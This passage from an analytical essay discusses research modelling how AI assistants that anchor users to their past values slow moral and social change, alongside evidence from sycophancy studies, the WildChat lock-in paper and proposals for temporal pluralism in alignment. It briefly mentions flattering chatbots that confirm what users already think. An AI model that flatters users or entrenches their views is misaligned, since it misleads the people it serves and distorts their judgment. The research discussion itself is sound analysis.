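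The delay could also slow down the environment itself. Laws and institutions respond to what people value, so Tomašev and colleagues add a version in which E moves towards the population's average at a rate k. The speed of change then falls to

v ÷ [1 + (k/w) × (1 + a/r)],

where v is the speed that outside forces alone would produce. With the numbers above and k = 0.02, society changes at half that speed, compared with 83% if nobody had an assistant. The lag also shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25, because the environment now moves more slowly. Someone who measured only the gap between people and their institutions would conclude that things had improved.

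The simplest remedy is to make the assistant update faster. Raising r from 0.05 to 0.5 cuts the lag in the example from 0.5 to 0.14. But the assistant would then also follow noise, because its estimate would carry only as much information as three equally weighted answers, down from 39. Tomašev and colleagues warn that rapid updating could make the system swing back and forth.

They also test two versions of an assistant that adapts only when necessary. In the first, the alignment strength falls when the user is far from the environment and recovers once she has caught up. After a shock, this lets users catch up when a constant strength of 0.8 would have held them back. But the assistant's estimate stays near the old values, so when its influence returns, it pulls the user back towards them. The second version largely prevents this by also updating the estimate faster while the gap is large.

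### What nobody has measured

Both adaptive versions need an estimate of how far the user is from E. Tomašev and colleagues say that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals. That understates the difficulty, because no one has shown that a given society has a single best set of values, let alone how to measure it. In the model, E is whatever maximises people's success under current conditions. But a society can reward cruelty or cowardice, and the person who adapts fastest to such a society does not have the best values. The researchers say that they make no ethical claims, and that resisting social change may sometimes be a moral duty. But a company that built such an assistant would have to choose a signal to stand for E, and would thereby decide what its users should come to value.

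Tomašev and colleagues also assume that the assistant pulls its user towards her past values. They prove that raising alignment strength always increases the steady error, so the best strength is zero. This follows almost directly from the set-up, because the assistant learns about the environment only from its user and its only influence is to pull her back. A real assistant might tell its user about changed conditions sooner than her friends would.

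Experiments show that chatbots influence people, but not that they pull people towards their own past views. In the ChatGPT study of moral dilemmas, participants moved towards whichever side the chatbot had argued for. Flattering chatbots come closer to the model because they confirm what a user already thinks, but the studies of them were too short to show whether users change less over the years than they otherwise would. Researchers could test this directly by giving some users an assistant months later than others, as suggested above for measuring influence.

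There is a little evidence from real use. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) found that the range of concepts in WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots, narrowed around the release of new model versions. The paper claims only partial support for its hypothesis that feedback between people and models, combined with too much trust, can entrench false beliefs. The narrowing may also have occurred because new models attracted different users or tasks, and a narrower range of concepts in conversations does not necessarily mean a narrower range of moral views.

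No one has measured w, the rate at which adults learn better values, either. The panel studies suggest that it is very low on most moral questions. A low w makes the lag long with or without an assistant, so the model would predict that societies hardly ever keep up. But the simulations leave out new generations, who in reality do much of the catching up. Young people who formed their views under present conditions would shorten the lag, but if assistants taught them outdated values, they would start out behind.

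### When a slow assistant would be better

Suppose instead that the society in the example is drifting towards persecuting a minority. The arithmetic stays the same, but the assistant that kept its user 50 steps behind now protects her, while a freely adapting assistant helps her adjust to the persecution. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model doesn't distinguish harmful change from useful change, and they note that holding on to earlier preferences may protect people when, for example, human rights are eroding.

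The adaptive versions are the most vulnerable to a sudden moral collapse. They stop holding the user to her old values when the gap between her and the environment is largest. A collapse produces such a gap just as a sudden improvement does, so these assistants would stop holding her to those values when doing so was most useful.

One response is to fix a few protections in place, such as a refusal to help persecute anyone, and let everything else adapt. Many countries do something similar by making constitutional rights harder to change than ordinary laws. But the fixed list reflects the views of the people who wrote it. A list based on majority opinion would have left out same-sex marriage in 1996 but included it in 2022. The argument for a short list is therefore stronger when it forbids a system to harm people than when it settles a moral question that people still dispute.

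Whether an assistant should follow a user's changed view also depends on whose decision it is helping with. If a user who once supported same-sex marriage now opposes it, her assistant can reasonably follow her new view when helping her write to her representative. But if she is an official processing another couple's marriage licence, the assistant shouldn't follow her view, because the law and the couple's rights settle the matter. Most of the danger in a highly adaptive assistant comes from the second kind of task, and a rule based on the user's role can limit that danger without requiring anyone to decide whether society is improving.

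### Different groups at different times

A society's average values can also hide differences between its groups. Tomašev and colleagues consider two groups whose best values are +1 and −1. If social influence is as strong as learning, the groups end up at +1/3 and −1/3, which suits neither. Values written by developers can have the same effect. If every assistant favours the middle because its developer wrote principles that do, the two groups' values move closer together even if their members never meet.

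In *Pluralistic Alignment over Time*, Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) suggest temporal pluralism as an alternative to the average. An AI system that makes many decisions would reflect different people's values at different times. They want to evaluate such a system by how satisfied each person is over the whole period, taking into account that satisfaction changes.

Taking turns is attractive in the closely divided kidney choice described earlier because it would not overrule the minority every time. The system would favour Patient A in 54 of every 100 such cases and Patient B in 46, in line with how participants leaned. The patients could still complain that their chances depended on whose turn it was, so the system would have to keep the order random and publish the rule.

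*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* mentions turn-taking and queuing as models but leaves open which scheme to use. It also leaves open whether to combine each person's satisfaction over time first, or everyone's satisfaction at each moment first. The order can change the result. Suppose two people take turns, so that one scores 10 and then 0, and the other 0 and then 10. If we add up each person's scores and take the lower total, the result is 10, which is as good as an equal split. If we take the lower score at each moment and add those, the result is 0.

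Turn-taking suits frequent, separate decisions, but not marriage law, because people couldn't plan their lives around marriages that were valid only in alternate years. A society still needs to argue and vote on decisions that have to last and apply to everyone.

The shares also go out of date. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026), following Klassen and colleagues, notes that a set of responses that reflected a population's range of views at one time may no longer do so later. A chatbot that matched American opinion on same-sex relations in 2001 would have presented acceptance as the minority view. To keep it matched, its developer would have had to raise the share of accepting responses for two decades and then lower it. A scheme of turns has the same weakness. It also needs a rule for newcomers, because if turns go only to people who were adults when the system was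 built, the generation most likely to disagree with its elders gets none.
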